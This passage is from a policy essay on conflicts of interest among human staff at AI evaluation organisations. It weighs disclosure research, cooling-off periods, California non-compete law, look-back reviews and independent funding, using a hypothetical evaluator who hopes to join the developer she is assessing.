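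The American doctors may have reacted more because they knew the study's purpose. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that they had been told the trials weren't real and that the study was about funding disclosure. They also saw three funding statements side by side, whereas the Dutch and French doctors saw one summary each and didn't know the purpose. Most readers of an AI evaluation are more like the Dutch and French doctors, because they read a single report and aren't looking for the conflict note.

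None of these three experiments can show whether disclosure made readers better judges, because nobody knew how much distrust the trials deserved. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors would ignore good research. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* suggests that the distrust could be rational, since a reader can't see data that a company withheld or a negative trial it never published. This argument is stronger for AI evaluations, because readers also can't see confidential evidence or criticisms that were dropped. It justifies some distrust, but readers can't use it to work out how much.

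Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, gave people a task and advice of varying quality. Advisers with a conflict of interest often gave unbiased advice, and in those cases disclosing the conflict could hurt people by putting them off good advice. But disclosure improved people's performance when they could also consult an adviser without a conflict.

### Pressure and false reassurance

Disclosing a conflict can make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers had a reason to recommend the worse of two lotteries. Without disclosure, 52% of the people they advised followed a biased recommendation. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, partly because they didn't want to deprive the adviser of a reward. In a further experiment, 84% complied when the adviser told them about the conflict, compared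 with 52% when a third party did.

A journalist reading an evaluation at home feels little of this pressure, but Mara's colleagues may feel a lot of it. If she tells them in a meeting that she hopes for a job at Northlake and then defends a lenient grade, objecting could seem like an accusation. It might be easier for them if a manager told them instead and she left the room while they graded.

Readers may also mistake a conflict for a qualification. In a study by Sah and colleagues, about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon discuss two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't, and the men trusted his expertise more. A disclosure such as "Formerly a researcher at Northlake" could have the same effect in an evaluation report. Readers might be right to value the experience, but the disclosure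 would then have raised their trust instead of prompting caution.

### Two notes on the same evaluation

Suppose Mara's team reports that Northlake's new model completed 30 of 80 dangerous tasks. Northlake has promised to delay release if a model completes 60. The evaluator could publish this note:

> Members of our team may have professional or financial relationships with AI developers, including Northlake. We manage these under our internal policy.

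Or it could publish this one:

> One of our five evaluators interviewed for a job at Northlake during testing. She ran all 80 tasks and decided when to stop trying, but did not write the conclusion. A colleague with no tie to Northlake repeated 20 of the tasks and spent twice as long on each. The model completed 8 of those 20 in the first tests and 9 in the second.

Readers of the first note can't tell whether anyone has a tie, or which result it might affect. They can ignore the note, ask the evaluator, or distrust the whole report, which would mean discounting work by the four evaluators who have no tie.

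From the second note, a reader can tell that any leniency would have entered during elicitation and probably made the score too low. The repeated tasks give a rough idea of its size. Nine successes instead of eight would raise the full score from 30 to about 34, although one extra success in 20 could be luck. A true score of 60 would mean Mara missed as many successes as she found, which the second test makes unlikely, so the reader can reasonably accept that the model is below the limit. If the limit were 33, the reader should want someone else to repeat the other 60 tasks.

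Most of this benefit comes from the colleague's results, which play the same role as Robertson's unconflicted adviser. Without them, readers of the note would know which way to correct the score but not how far, and that may not be enough. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the source was trying to push their answer up, others that it was trying to push it down, and others that it "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The suggested figures influenced their answers just as strongly whichever warning they read.

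Specific notes may also reduce trust in an evaluator more than vague ones. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested, on 40 readers, notes disclosing the use of AI in news articles. Only detailed notes lowered trust, but both detailed and one-line notes made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed ones. If people react similarly to notes about conflicts of interest, an evaluator that wants to look trustworthy has a reason to choose a vague note, even though a specific one gives readers something to check.

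## Which stronger rules could be adopted, and what would they cost?

Evaluators could require staff to report job discussions with developers, publish where departing staff go and recheck those people's recent work, probably for less than the price of one serious audit. These rules would also help when a tester hopes to work for a developer, which is the conflict of interest that existing rules handle worst. A compulsory waiting period before joining a developer would cost more, and California law makes it hard to enforce. Having an outside body choose and pay evaluators would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. It would greatly reduce pressure on the evaluator as an organisation, but would have little effect on an individual tester who hopes for a job at a developer.

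### Stricter rules for deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Brundage of AVERI, contains the most detailed proposals. Its many other authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so evaluators helped write rules that would bind them, though its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Its cost figures are the authors' own loose estimates.

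| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it asks on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard conflict-of-interest disclosures |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Stricter financial disclosure, payment from someone other than the developer |
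| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several teams with no shared dependencies, probably with government involvement |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-3 is very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

Cooling-off periods start only at the second level. The reasoning seems to be that readers should rely less on a short audit, so its auditors can have more ties to the developer. But a single small team may do an entire AAL-1 audit, and one lenient person can affect the result more in a small team.

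### Selling shares and reporting job talks

Under the equity rule in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a researcher who owns shares in a developer would have to either sell them before leading an audit of that developer, or disclose them and take a smaller role. Selling the shares would remove only the equity tie, not any other ties the researcher has to the developer.

The seller bears most of the cost. The authors acknowledge that former employees of private companies may struggle to sell their shares at short notice, as Barnes did. An evaluator could assign them to other developers' models until they can sell. A forced seller also gives up any later rise in the price. If Mara, the hypothetical researcher, sold her $200,000 of Northlake shares and they then doubled, she would have missed a $200,000 gain to remove the $2,000 incentive from the earlier example. A small exemption, like the one for American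 officials, would avoid the worst of these cases. For auditors who own a developer's shares through an index fund, the authors suggest adapting rules that other professions already have.

Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1's employment question misses pending job offers. The AI Evaluator Forum could start by adding a question about them, but the team fills in the form at the end, so the answer would only inform readers. To protect the finding itself, an evaluator could copy the rule for federal officials. Anyone who gave a developer's recruiter any answer except a refusal would tell a named colleague that day and stop making decisions about that developer's models until the talks ended. This would take those decisions away from Mara once she was in talks with Northlake. It would do nothing about the $90,000 incentive while she was only hoping for a job there, because she would have nothing to report.

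Requiring evaluators' staff to disclose job talks with a developer would cost little money but could be awkward. Telling an employer that you might leave can harm your position even if you stay, and in an organisation of 35 people, colleagues will guess why someone has suddenly left a project, so some people would keep quiet. The developer could help by promising, in its contract with the evaluator, to report talks with anyone who had assessed its models in the past year, so that an employee could not hide them alone. It would have to warn candidates first, since many people look for jobs in confidence.

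### A wait before changing sides

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The rule is fairly simple to apply to someone arriving from a developer, because the evaluator can hire them immediately and assign them other companies' models. The main drawback is that, during the cooling-off period, the evaluator can't use their recent knowledge of the company they left to assess its models.

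Where a long wait would exclude too many people, the authors suggest letting someone who had recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task while another person led the audit. The auditor would have to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might be a "front" for a subcontractor who did all the work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing.

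A wait for someone leaving an evaluator is harder, because somebody has to support them in the meantime.

### Estimate 1: paid leave for leavers

Suppose an evaluator has 35 staff, as METR had in the summer of 2026, pays each $400,000 a year, and keeps paying full salary during the wait to everyone who leaves for a developer. That salary is near the middle of METR's advertised range for evaluators and probably too high for its other staff. Ignoring taxes and benefits, the yearly cost is 35 × the share of staff who leave for a developer each year × $400,000 × the length of the wait in years.

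| Share leaving for developers each year | Leavers | Six-month wait | One-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 | $280,000 | $560,000 |
| 16% | 5.6 | $1.12 million | $2.24 million |
| 22% | 7.7 | $1.54 million | $3.08 million |

The first row assumes Kwa was the only METR researcher to join a developer in the past year. The second assumes the three other known former technical staff also joined developers in that year, and the third uses the top of the confidence interval around Kwa's single case. At 4%, six months of leave would cost 2% of the evaluator's $14 million payroll, or a little over a quarter of the price of a basic AAL-2 audit. At 16%, it would cost more than the audit.

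Staff who leave would lose money too. Mara would earn $850,000 a year at Northlake, so six months on her old salary would cost her $225,000. If she planned to leave Northlake on a fixed date two years from now, the wait would reduce the extra pay from moving from $900,000 to $675,000. A harsh report that lowered her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points would then cost her $67,500 instead of $90,000. With a one-year wait, it would cost her $45,000.

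An unpaid six-month wait would reduce the incentive almost as far, to $47,500, but only people with savings could afford one. If Mara would stay at Northlake for two years no matter when she started, a paid wait would only delay her gain and hardly weaken the incentive.

A waiting period would also make Mara's knowledge of the evaluator's unpublished tests less useful to Northlake, and make her less likely to be answering her old team's questions about a model she had been assessing the month before.

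### Why California law gets in the way

METR is in Berkeley, and OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a company. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce such contracts signed in other states.

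In the leading case, Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the audit firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served. The firm argued that such a narrow restriction should be lawful, but in 2008 the California Supreme Court disagreed and held the clause void. An evaluator's clause barring Mara from working for Northlake, the company she had just assessed, would be very similar.

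METR could pay her to stay at home through a notice period, but she could still resign and start at Northlake the next day. To prevent that, the rule would have to bind someone other than METR.

The developer could promise not to hire anyone from the assessment team for six months after the report. California courts are more tolerant of restraints between businesses, but they don't enforce all of them. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a consulting firm's contract barred its client from hiring any of the firm's staff for a year. The client hired someone who had never worked on its project, and an appeal court refused to enforce the clause. The court left open whether a clause covering only staff who had done work for the client might be valid. A promise limited to the six members of an embedded team would have a better chance of being enforced than one covering all of METR.

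Developers would probably each need to promise separately not to recruit evaluators, because an agreement among them could break antitrust law. American authorities have used that law against technology companies that agreed not to recruit one another's engineers.

The other option is to disqualify the evaluator, much as American law makes an audit firm give up a client that has hired a senior member of the firm's audit team. Mara could take the job, but her old employer couldn't assess Northlake for a year. This rule restrains her only indirectly, so it would probably be easier to defend in court.

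However, her colleagues would lose access to Northlake through no fault of their own, and Northlake could get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A better rule would penalize Northlake instead. If it hired Mara too soon, it could no longer cite her report as independent evidence that its model was safe until someone without ties had checked the report.

Legislators could avoid this problem by writing a cooling-off period into an auditing statute. A California statute could make an exception to section 16600, and a federal statute could override it.

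### Rechecking the work and recording the move

Where a waiting period is impossible, it would help for evaluators to carry out look-back reviews, as rating agencies do. An evaluator could review its work whenever a staff member joined a developer within a year of assessing it. Colleagues without conflicts of interest would reread the test logs, regrade any disputed results and, if the model was still available, repeat a sample of the tests.

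Each review would cost about $31,000 in salary if two people on $400,000 a year spent two weeks on it. Review is the only proposal that deals well with a recruiter's approach just after publication, as in the version of Mara's case where Northlake's recruiter first wrote to her two days after her report came out. In that version she had nothing to disclose during the evaluation, but a colleague could still find out whether she had stopped testing too early.

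The reviewer needs records to examine, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. Access may be a bigger obstacle, because Northlake would have to let the evaluator reopen a report that Northlake was happy with and whose author it now employs. The evaluator would therefore need to secure a year's continued access to the records before the first assessment began.

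A public register would make moves easier to notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests one that lists auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, proposes a different kind in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*. It wants professional bodies for evaluators to publish lists of their members and the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Clients could then check who was qualified and who had broken the rules, but they couldn't see who had interviewed for a job at a developer such as Anthropic.

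The Partnership's key recommendations include ethical standards, peer review and complaints procedures, but they don't cover shares, job negotiations or waiting periods. A professional body could add rules on these to its ethical standards. It could also investigate possible breaches, because the Partnership suggests that members' contracts might give overseers access to confidential client information.

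A register of moves would need to record only the dates, the developers each leaver had assessed in the past two years, their next employer, and whether anyone had reviewed their work. Bak-Coleman used public sources and a lot of help from AI to make an interactive map of the links between evaluators, AI companies, charities and billionaires, with a source for each link. He says it is by no means exhaustive. An evaluator already knows where most of its leavers went, so its register could be far more complete.

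The main drawback of publishing staff moves is the loss of privacy. A junior tester may not want a public record of every job, and in Britain an evaluator would need a lawful basis under data-protection law to publish one. The evaluator could leave out the name and say only that one of the five people who tested a model in March had joined its developer in June. Readers would still know which report to look at again.

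### A second reviewer without ties

A second reviewer checks the work rather than the person, so the review is useful even when nobody has declared a conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision, among the checks that assessments need. The AI Evaluator Forum wants several evaluation organisations inside each developer. It also asks developers to encourage these organisations to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the developer's employees.

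The cost of having a second person check an audit depends on how much of the work they repeat. Repeating a quarter of a $1 million audit would cost roughly $250,000. Having a colleague regrade only the disagreements would cost a few days' pay. A reviewer from another organisation would be more independent of the first team's managers, but might be friends with the same people at the developer.

An evaluator also has to have someone left to do it.

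### Estimate 2: who remains after recusals

Suppose an evaluator has 25 technical staff and six are embedded at another developer, leaving 19 for a new assessment before any recusals. Suppose also that only three of the 19 have a skill the work needs, such as attacking a developer's monitoring systems, and the evaluator wants two of them, one to do the work and one to check it. The last column assumes each of the three is as likely as anyone else to have a tie, independently of the others.

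| Share who must recuse | Staff left, out of 19 | Chance that fewer than two of the three specialists remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 3% |
| 20% | 15 | 10% |
| 40% | 11 | 35% |
| 60% | 8 | 65% |

Even with 60% recused, the evaluator could fill a team of six if everyone else were free. If half of the 19 were busy with other work, it would fall just short with 40% recused. The shortage of specialists becomes a problem at much lower recusal rates. An evaluator could reduce that shortage by training a fourth person or borrowing one from another organisation.

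The share of staff a rule would exclude depends on what counts as a tie. At least three of METR's staff are publicly known to have worked at OpenAI, at least two at Google and at least one at Anthropic. A rule covering only former employers would therefore remove a few people from any one assessment, but one covering close friendships could remove many more, given the social ties METR has acknowledged.

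### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Several proposals would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, based on the spending figures they used in July 2025.

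An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so one company's contribution would pay for 10 to 50 audits a year. That is probably more than METR and Apollo together could staff.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund breaks the commercial tie between the evaluator and the developer, but it doesn't directly address shares or later jobs, which they name as threats to an assessor's independence. Mara could receive her salary from the fund and still hope to work for Northlake. They also suggest rotating assessors after a set period with one company and giving them a protected channel to report interference. Those two measures would help more with personal ties.

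The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would opt in and pay fees. Its four main recommendations are about audit firms and their funding, and none is specifically about staff moves. But a body that assigns evaluators could also enforce staff rules. Before each audit, it could ask the proposed team to disclose their shares, former jobs and current job applications, and send a different team if there were too many ties. No outside body has that power over METR or Apollo today.

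Staff would also move between an outside body and the developers it assesses. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models to this body up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities. The people running those tests would have the skills developers want, so they would need the same rules as METR's staff on discussing jobs with developers and holding their shares.

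Developers might resist losing control over who sees their models, and under a voluntary scheme they could refuse an unwelcome team. At least one developer has accepted part of the idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* says payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but it recommends no specific payment model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

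### Would strict rules drive experts away?

The main objection to these rules is that too few people can do the work already. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there aren't enough people with the right skills to staff a strong auditing system such as the one in a Massachusetts bill, which would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the specialised workforce at a few hundred full-time staff. If some of them had to sell their shares, wait six months between jobs or avoid the company they know best, a few might go straight to a developer instead.

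Gyges complains both that METR isn't independent enough of Anthropic and that it has too few staff to check the company. Applying accountants' independence rules to METR would make it more independent but worsen its staff shortage, at least at first.

One reply is that the supply of experts isn't fixed. Fortune (2026) published the argument that if Congress required independent verification, the work would become a separate field and attract engineers, security researchers and auditors. That is plausible, since company audits support a large profession, but training people takes time. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests academics and graduate students as a quicker source, since many have the technical skills and could use the extra income. They may have fewer ties to developers now, though graduate students are likely to be looking for jobs soon.

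Lawmakers could also phase the rules in. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent organisations existed. CAISI might have to do much of that work, and it has far fewer resources than its British counterpart.

The objection is also much stronger against some rules than others. Having to report a job interview or appear in a register doesn't stop anyone from taking a job. A one-year ban on assessing a former employer moves a researcher to a different project. Economists who modelled the American government's one-year ban on contacting a former agency estimated that doubling its length would barely reduce the number of recruits. That estimate may not apply to AI evaluators, because government work attracts different people, few of whom are giving up a job worth $850,000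 a year.

A long wait before joining any developer would do the most damage. Kempf found that more accurate rating analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks, so such a rule might put off the people an evaluator most wants to hire. A wait that covered only the developer a researcher had just assessed would put off fewer of these people, since they could still join its competitors.
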